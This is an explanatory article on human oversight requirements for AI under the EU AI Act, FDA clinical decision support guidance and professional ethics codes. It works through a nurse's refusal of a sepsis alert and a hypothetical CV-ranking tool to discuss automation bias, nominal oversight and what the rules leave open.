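# Human oversight of AI in the EU AI Act, FDA device rules and professional ethics codes: what is required and where it falls short

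## What human oversight means and why three kinds of rule rely on it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system and can question, override or stop it. Three kinds of rule depend on that person noticing when the system is wrong and being able to do something about it. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of certain systems to build them so that people can oversee them. United States medical device law leaves some clinical software unregulated if a clinician can check the basis of its recommendations. Professional codes in fields such as medicine and law hold the licensed user responsible for the result, whatever software they consulted.

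### One alert and the duties around it

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a case described by Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as protocol prescribed. Hart then saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that a routine volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that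 AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff.

In the United States, the legal duties of the software's maker depend first on whether the product is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alert as an example of a device. On that reading, its maker has to comply with device law. In the EU, the maker of a similar product would be a "provider", the AI Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk under the Act because device law already requires an outside body to assess them. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

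The hospital would be a "deployer", an organisation or professional using the system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The FDA's guidance contains no matching duty for a hospital because it covers which software counts as a device.

The AI Act's oversight articles place duties on providers and deployers, who must equip an employed nurse for oversight. The nurse's personal duty to the patient comes from elsewhere, chiefly from the rules attached to the licence. Hart's refusal rested on that duty, and he might have been held accountable under it if he had given the fluids and harmed the patient.

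None of the EU duties would yet protect a patient like this one, because they do not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a pending reform of EU device law would stop the high-risk requirements from applying to such devices directly.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

People use "human oversight" for very different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower working definition, in which oversight is a deliberate human activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when needed. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to give someone the role and train them for it. The paper measures effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so a person's presence alone does not count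 as success.

Their medical example is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist who reads the scan with the software's help is doing the task. A senior radiologist who audits those readings is overseeing the task, and so is a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy. One person may hold several of these roles, but the roles require different information and amounts of time.

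The related phrase "human in the loop" could mean any of three things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses supply material for further training.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a cleaner test, which is to ask what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process would stop, the person is a gate. A doctor who must sign off every prescription is a gate, even if signing has become routine. If the process would continue, the person is at most a switch, able to redirect it but not needed for it to run. Baum and Laux find this division between two adjacent levels of a well-known scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human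 approves, so silence stops the action. At level six, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action, so silence lets it proceed.

Review after the event differs from monitoring because it comes too late to stop a decision. An auditor who reads last week's logs can have the system adjusted or retrained, but cannot change last week's decisions. If a hospital held a batch of results until someone had checked them, the checker could still stop a bad one despite the delay, and Baum and Laux would class that as delayed monitoring.

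Hart's case involved more than one of these. The sepsis alert appeared without anyone's approval, so the staff could only react to it. The fluids needed a nurse to start them, so Hart was a gate for the treatment. A committee that later counted the hospital's false alerts would be reviewing afterwards. Its review would come too late for this patient, but it might get the alert changed for future dialysis patients, which Hart could not do from the bedside.

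Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for a person outside the process who can correct it. In their view, someone whose approval the process needs is part of that process, and a person who approves everything is not overseeing it. They contrast the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", with the AI Act, which requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. A perfunctory human step might be enough to avoid the first law's restriction, but it would not meet the second law's requirement. The warning about empty approval is sound, but the narrow definition fits hospitals and law offices badly, because the person who approves there is usually also the only one in a position to object. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles and treat the combination as a design problem.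 In the broader sense, approving each decision counts as oversight so long as the approver can question the output and refuse it.

### Automation bias

The best-known reason a person in any of these positions may fail is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, such as giving the fluids to the dialysis patient because the alert called for them. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came, such as when a nurse passes over a patient in the early stages of sepsis because the software shows no alert.

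Bad advice and missed cases call for different protection. Requiring approval gives the reviewer at least a chance to catch bad advice, but it doesn't help when the software misses a case, because there is nothing to approve. To catch a missed case, someone has to keep checking the patient independently of the software, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

The FDA adds that automation bias grows when a situation is urgent, since the user has too little time to weigh other information. This is one reason it treats a sepsis alarm differently from software that a doctor can consult without time pressure. EU law also requires providers, under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. People can be aware of a bias and still be affected by it, and experiments are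 needed to measure how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

People who use a system for a long time may come to depend on it in a subtler way. Baum and Laux give the hypothetical example of an intensive care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. Even when the clinician overrides an alert, that judgment is no longer fully independent of the software. The example suggests a problem for any rule that treats experience with a system as a qualification for overseeing it.

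However, people can also accept a wrong output for reasons other than automation bias. The charge nurse in Nevada may have trusted the alert too much, or may have been following a protocol that turned alerts into orders. Training might help with excessive trust, but the hospital decides who may depart from the protocol, and that decision would constrain even a nurse who fully understood the software's weaknesses.

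### Substantive and nominal oversight

Oversight is *substantive* when the person can detect the system's errors and change the outcome, and does so. It is *nominal* when it exists on paper but rarely could or does change an outcome. The two cannot be distinguished by the number of overrides alone, because a reviewer who checks a hundred correct recommendations and accepts them all leaves the same record as one who accepts them without reading. The difference is visible only in how reviewers respond when the system is wrong.

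Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break the requirement into four conditions:

- **Causal power:** some action is open to the person that would avert the risk.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows that the risk is imminent and which action would avert it.
- **Self-control:** the person is actually able to carry that action out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to avert the risk.

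Hart met the second condition because he had examined the patient and understood what the catheter meant. He also wanted to protect her and could hold his ground. But he had only partial causal power. He could withhold the fluids, but the woman still needed treatment for her blood pressure, and a physician had to order a different one. Without a physician in earshot, he might have achieved much less with the same knowledge.

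A second nurse's experience shows how a hospital's policy can provide for oversight that is missing in practice. Melissa Beebe of UC Davis Health, in California, felt bound to act on a sepsis alert that she thought was mistaken. "I know the right thing to do and I can't do it," she said, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. The test for sepsis came back negative. UC Davis replied that the protocol was a recommendation, that nurses should use their clinical judgment, and that they face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. If both accounts are right, Beebe could have overridden the alert but didn't believe she could, and an inspector reading the policy would have concluded that human oversight was in place.

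Gaube and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. This creates an illusion of control and provides someone to blame.

### Three legal forms

The rules differ in legal force as well as in content. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it is directly binding in every member state without national legislation. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

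The American rule consists of a binding statute and nonbinding FDA guidance on how to read it. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which, as the FDA explains, removed certain software from the legal definition of a medical device. The statute sets four criteria for clinical decision support, which is software that gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care. The last criterion concerns whether a health professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA states that its guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, and that a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute. The guidance still matters a great deal in practice because it shows companies which products the agency intends to pursue.

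Professional rules vary the most in whether they can be enforced. A state medical or nursing board can discipline a licence holder and, in serious cases, take away the licence. The American Medical Association is a voluntary body, so its ethics code has no such force of its own. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct are a template that binds lawyers only where a state has adopted a version of it. Advice on AI from a professional body may therefore be an enforceable duty, a strong indication of how a board would interpret an existing duty, or only advice. Licensing also matters to the American device rule. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified, and it treats software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers as a device.

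The person's role differs across the three kinds of rule. Under the AI Act, the overseer guards against the risk that remains after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. In American device law, the clinician's ability to check the software is a reason to leave it unregulated. Under the professional codes, the licensed person is responsible for the work.

A failure to check therefore has different consequences under each kind of rule. Under the AI Act, an inattentive overseer weakens one safeguard among several, because the provider must also meet standards for matters such as data and accuracy. When software falls outside the American definition of a device, the FDA has not reviewed it before it reaches the clinic, so catching errors depends far more on the clinician's attention. Under a professional code, failing to check may itself be a breach.

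Some critics of this reliance on people argue that oversight gives false assurance. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher whom Andrews quotes in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is overseeing it. Other critics would rather test the AI's competence than count on a person to catch its mistakes. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, holds a similar view. He asked in Scientific American why medicine has no system for catching faulty algorithms before hospitals use them, and drew a comparison with new drugs.

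## The EU AI Act's approach: systems built so that trained people can oversee them

The AI Act requires both software testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider has to manage its risks, check the data behind it, document it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 14(2), in the European Commission's text, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the other requirements.

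### The legislators' case for oversight

*Recital 73*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the legislators' reasons for the Act's approach to oversight. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles and are not binding on their own. This one calls for systems whose functioning people can oversee, so that they can keep each system to its intended use and address its effects for as long as it operates. Where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. It should also help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene.

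The best argument for this arrangement is that the provider and the buyer can know and do different things. A hospital or employer usually can't add a stop control to software it has bought, or find out unaided where the software performs badly. The provider can do both before the sale, but it doesn't see the individual patient. The maker of the Nevada sepsis alert could not have learned from advance testing that this particular woman had a dialysis catheter, but a nurse at the bedside could see it.

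Oversight is also meant to address harms that an accuracy test may miss. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the overseer's role includes protecting fundamental rights as well as dealing with inaccurate output. A hiring tool might predict very well which applicants a firm would have chosen and still put women at a disadvantage, especially if the firm did so in the past.

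Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and that keeping a human in the loop is not feasible in all cases. As a remedy, Parliament wanted safety by design and meaningful oversight by trained people. The final recitals omit the warning, but the Act keeps the remedy by making the provider responsible for design and the deployer responsible for choosing a trained overseer.

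### What the provider has to build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. A thorough review before launch would therefore not be enough. The word "effectively" is the closest the article comes to a performance standard, and much of the legal argument about Article 14 depends on it.

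Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For an automated insulin pump, a built-in measure could be a hard limit on the dose, and a deployer measure could be a clinic rule that a doctor approves each dose. Because a provider can rely on deployer measures alone, it could leave much of the work to its customers, although it would still have to show that its design allows effective oversight.

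Article 14(4) then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available;
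- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar.

Judged by the four conditions that Sterz, Baum and colleagues set for effective oversight, this list is strong on knowledge and power to act but has little on motivation. An overseer may fully understand the output and have all the necessary controls, yet have no reason to use them because the employer rewards speed. The Act leaves that problem almost entirely to the deployer.

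Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has tried to turn the list into practical steps. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) uses the insulin pump as an example and recommends that a doctor validate or adjust each proposed dose before the patient receives it. For high-risk uses in general, AESIA favours human approval before each action and advises against relying on review afterwards, because harm to a person's rights may be hard to reverse. It also recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the one the person chose. Article 14 itself is less strict and allows a system to run without approval of each output if the oversight suits the risk.

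### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has one stricter rule, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Both people are gates in Baum and Laux's terms. In the recital, the legislators justified the extra check by citing the serious consequences of a wrong match.

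The recital also limits the burden of the check. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. It could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not whether the second person looked at the faces or only at the first person's answer. A deployer could make their judgements more independent by hiding the first answer from the second person, but Article 14 doesn't mention this.

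The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers two separate verifications disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the legislators' reason for the rule is especially strong there. The exception applies only if another EU or national law establishes it.

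Article 26 separately limits police use of the technology on recorded material. To search for a particular suspect or convicted offender, the deployer must obtain authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. Authorisation is not required to initially identify a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. In the European Commission's text, law enforcement authorities also may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. These limits still apply if a country waives the requirement for a second verifier, but an authorisation to search does not confirm that the resulting match is correct.

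### What the deployer has to do

Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe the human oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting output, and, where appropriate, give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

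Article 13 requires accuracy figures for the system, but not for how well people perform when they use it, such as how many of its errors trained users noticed in a trial. A hospital could learn that an alert is wrong one time in ten without learning whether nurses tend to spot the wrong ones.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Authority" and "support" are probably the most useful of these terms. A reviewer whose manager forbids departures from the software's recommendation lacks authority, even if the provider has built in override controls. "Support" could reasonably include enough time and access to a specialist, although the Act does not define it. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight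 measures.

Oversight training is separate from general AI literacy, the Act's term for staff knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly. Legislators rewrote the literacy duty in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures that support literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The same amendments did not change Articles 14 and 26, so an employer could not use the weaker literacy rule to excuse an incompetent overseer of a high-risk system.

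Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The duty to suspend falls on the organisation and applies to the whole system, so it would not require a nurse or recruiter to reject a particular output.

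Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe their oversight arrangements before they start using a system, as part of a fundamental rights impact assessment that identifies who might be harmed and how. For most listed high-risk uses, the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. For certain credit and insurance uses, it applies to any deployer. Recital 96's examples of public services include education, healthcare, social services and housing.

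The assessment must include "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures", according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. It must also set out what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and updates them when circumstances change. The authority could use the results to compare the plan with what staff do. But the article requires a description of the measures, which a deployer can write accurately without knowing whether they work.

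### Explanations and fines

The Act also gives some rights to people affected by these systems. A deployer that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. If the resulting decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 lets that person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover critical infrastructure or systems that are high-risk only because they form part of a regulated product. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

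BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that the explanation required by the article has to enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That reading would be the most useful for oversight, because a rejected applicant could ask what the human reviewer contributed. However, the article's wording does not entitle the applicant to a fresh decision, only to an explanation, and a deployer might truthfully describe the AI system's role without revealing that its reviewers have never disagreed with the system.

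Article 99, in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a provider that breaches its main duties or a deployer that breaches Article 26. The provider's duties include making the system comply with Article 14. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover would risk at most €60,000. These fines apply to providers and deployers, so an employee who oversees the system would not normally face them.

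Articles 27 and 86 are not on Article 99's list of duties that carry the €15 million fine. Member states must still provide penalties for any infringement of the Act, but these may differ between countries. Each state also decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined, which matters for Article 27 because many of the deployers it covers are public bodies. The Commission's AI Office has wider powers over the systems it supervises itself and can impose fines for breaches of any provision. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the amendments, those powers apply to a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the same corporate group, so they would not cover an employer that buys a hiring tool from another company.

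### What the wording leaves open

Article 14(4) requires that overseers "are enabled" to do the five things on its list, "as appropriate and proportionate". An overseer who is able to override a recommendation may never do so, and the Act does not require anyone to override a wrong output. Nor does it set a share of errors that overseers must detect or a minimum time for each case. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" makes the duty even more flexible, because a provider can argue that an elaborate safeguard would cost too much for the risk involved.

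There are good reasons not to set a single target for every system. The same article covers border checks, exam marking and credit scoring, and a detection rate that made sense for one would be arbitrary for another. A quota of overrides would be worse, since it would push reviewers to change correct results to meet it. On automation bias, Laux and Ruschemeier similarly think that fixing specific measures in advance for every use risks missing the context. But these reasons don't explain why the Act doesn't require providers to choose a suitable measure of success for their own systems and report the results.

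More detail may come from technical standards and Commission guidelines. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes standards for testing oversight as still under development, and AESIA describes its guide as a stopgap until they arrive. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat human oversight as a prerequisite for compliance, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by showing that a person oversees the system.

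### Does anyone have to reduce automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, but how much this demands depends on how the clause is read. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why legislators chose this bias alone. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual or a banner on the screen would satisfy.

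The literal wording supports the providers, since the legislators could have written "reduce" but did not. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the weak phrase may reflect scientific uncertainty about the causes of the bias and its remedies. A company facing a €15 million fine could also fairly object if an authority demanded a result that the text does not mention.

Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless argue that awareness alone is not enough. They reason that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, effectiveness is the legal test for everything in it, including the awareness clause. In their view, the requirement would be meaningless if a provider never checked whether its warning worked. If awareness does not reduce the bias, they think the provider should have to adopt proportionate measures that do, based on current research. They admit that it is uncertain whether the legislators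 thought awareness was sufficient.

Two other parts of Article 14 strengthen their case. According to its opening words, the list in Article 14(4) serves to implement the earlier paragraphs, so awareness is a means to effective oversight. Article 14(2) also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If a provider sells a tool to support recruiters' decisions, and busy recruiters predictably let the tool decide, the provider arguably has to design against that.

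On balance, the stronger reading is that a provider must take steps that have a real prospect of countering the bias. The text sets no figure for how much those steps must achieve, so an authority has no figure to enforce.

The awareness clause also binds the provider, although the deployer has far more influence over some causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the causes that Laux and Ruschemeier collect from the psychological literature include tiredness, workload, training and whether users are accountable for outcomes. They therefore read Article 26 together with Article 14. If the legislators considered automation bias important enough to name, then the "necessary" competence and support under Article 26 should include help against it. They call this reading plausible, which is about right, since Article 26 never mentions the bias.

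A strict duty could also cause harm, because warnings about over-reliance may make people reject correct output. Other research has found that people sometimes trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred the error of wrongly rejecting output because it at least leaves the decision with a person. That error still harms someone, such as an applicant whom the tool rightly ranked first but a wary recruiter passed over.

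Proving a breach would be hard in any case, because a single bad decision rarely shows bias and re-running the decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention.

AESIA's guide suggests a more direct method, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the deployer can see whether its staff catch them. In the insulin example, the system would propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to spot and correct the error. AESIA would confine this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause harm. That is sensible, but staff who know they are being tested may be more alert than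 usual, so the results would probably overstate how well they catch errors in normal use. Even so, such tests would give a deployer far better evidence than a signed statement that everyone had read the warning.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI and cover all the relevant biases. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be ideal, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost. A checklist verified by psychologists would be a cheaper substitute.

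### A tool that ranks job applicants

Recruitment is one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, and the duties for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. Suppose a private retailer buys a tool after that date to rank CVs. In each hiring round, the retailer receives 400 applications and one recruiter chooses twenty people to interview. For a year, the recruiter invites the tool's top twenty every time.

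| Duty | What it means here | What could comply with no ranking changed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, Article 14 | Build a screen on which the recruiter can see what lies behind a score, reorder or discard the list, and switch the ranking off | Working controls that the recruiter never uses |
| Provider, Article 13 | State the tool's accuracy, its known weaknesses, its oversight measures and, where appropriate, its results for different groups | Clear instructions that the recruiter has read |
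| Employer, Article 26(2) | Choose a recruiter with the competence, training, authority and support to disagree | A trained recruiter who is free to depart from the list and never does |
| Employer, Article 26(5) and (6) | Monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months | Logs that show agreement every time |
| Employer, Article 26(11) | Tell applicants that the employer uses the tool | A notice on the application form |
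| Employer, Article 86 | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision to a rejected applicant who asks | A true statement that the tool ranked the CVs and a recruiter approved the list |

The retailer would not need an Article 27 assessment because it is a private company that does not provide public services. A city council using the same tool would need one, and would have to describe the recruiter's role in that assessment.

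The retailer might have done nothing wrong, but nobody could tell from its records whether the recruiter ever opened a CV. A recruiter with four hours to read all 400 would have 36 seconds for each, and the Act does not specify whether that is enough. An authority could argue that such a workload denies the recruiter "necessary support". The retailer could answer that Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own staff.

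The ranking also hides strong candidates whom the tool wrongly places low. A recruiter who reads only the top twenty CVs may notice a weak candidate among them but will never see a strong one ranked 300th. To catch that error, someone would have to read a sample from further down the list. The provider could build such a sample into the screen or tell employers to draw one. Either would be a natural measure under Article 14(3), though the article does not specifically require it.

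Unfairness is also hard to oversee because the provider and employer may disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from earlier research in which the provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. Yet inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. They add that the provider's threshold would not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU discrimination law, which courts have applied more by context than by statistics. The recruiter could therefore notice the gap, consider it properly, and leave the list unchanged.

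An authority's options for responding to the retailer's unbroken year of agreement depend largely on how "effectively" is read. If the Act requires only that the recruiter could have intervened, the working controls, training record and warning about automation bias would probably be enough. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, the authority could ask the provider whether it had ever checked that its warning worked. If a provider had planted twenty badly misplaced CVs in a trial and found that recruiters caught only one, it would struggle to call its oversight effective. Providers therefore have a reason not to run such trials, unless authorities treat the lack of testing as a failure in itself.

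## Which systems the EU duties cover, from when, and who checks

Having a recruiter choose whom to interview does not stop the retailer's CV tool from being high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Classification depends on the use the provider intends for the system. A human reviewer doesn't change that use, so in the Commission's view human involvement "has no effect on the classification". At most, a provider can cite people's part in the process as evidence that its software performs only a minor task.

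### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI features that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

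The second route depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed count, so software isn't high-risk merely because a personnel department uses it. The Commission's draft excludes a tool that tracks a firm's reputation as an employer. It also excludes one that helps applicants tailor their CVs, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

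A provider's instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents largely determine which uses count as intended. This matters most for general-purpose chatbots. If a company presents one as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Terms of service that forbid ranking job applicants wouldn't change this if the company's advertisements show recruiters using the chatbot to rank them.

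An employer may also become the provider under Article 25 if it changes a system's intended purpose, for example by using a chatbot to rank CVs when the chatbot's maker has clearly excluded hiring. The employer would then have to meet the design requirements, including those on human oversight. Under the amended article, the original maker would not have to share documentation or give technical access if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer might then be unable to inspect the model for which it has to build effective oversight.

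### Four exceptions and the profiling rule

A provider whose system has a use listed in Annex III can still exempt it under Article 6(3) if the system is intended to do one of four things:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
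- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The legislators reasoned that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, filing documents under fixed headings is a narrow procedural task, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" involves a judgement. Software that relies on the second condition may refine or verify a person's work but must not produce a materially different result. Software that relies on the fourth may show an official the relevant legal provisions but may not recommend how to decide the case.

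The draft applies these conditions to a range of hiring tools.

| What the tool does | Commission's draft view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt | It answers only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
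| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt | The recruiter has already set the requirements |
| Writes a job description and works out the necessary qualifications itself | High-risk | It can substantially affect who gets the job |
| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | It plays no part in current recruitment |
| Looks for departures from past hiring patterns and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
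| Scores and ranks applicants for a recruiter who can override the result | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |

The two tools that write job descriptions differ only in who chooses the qualifications, but that choice can rule people out before anyone has applied. In the last example, the recruiter's power to override the ranking does not affect whether the high-risk rules apply. The Commission treats human review the same way in its example of software that gives applicants a risk score after a background check. The process formally includes review, but in practice the score heavily influences who advances. The oversight is therefore close to nominal, and the Commission counts the software's influence as a reason to apply the high-risk rules.

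A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exceptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how well people would do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be. In recruitment, this rule may matter more than the exceptions, because a tool that assesses applicants can hardly avoid evaluating them in this way. The retailer's ranking tool would almost certainly be high-risk for this reason alone.

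A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. If one module reformats CVs and another ranks them, the Commission would assess the combination. It takes the same view of AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

The third exception makes human review a condition of exemption. According to the European Commission, "proper" review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer should consider the original evidence along with the software's findings. Once a system is exempt, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to it, so nobody has a duty under them to give the reviewer training, authority or a usable interface, even though the exemption depends on the quality of the review.

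Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their reasoning before selling the system and register it in an EU database, although the 2026 amendment shortened the registration form. A national authority can ask for the assessment and, if it disagrees, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules. A provider that wrongly exempts its system may therefore sell it for some time before anyone outside the company examines the decision.

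The Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were originally due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version had not appeared by early December.

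### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In the recitals to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the legislators attribute the postponement to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. Companies had also lobbied for a two-year pause, including more than 110 based in the EU, IAPP reports.

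Article 111 will keep many systems outside the duties after those dates. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. The Commission's draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the amended article ties it to the new start dates.

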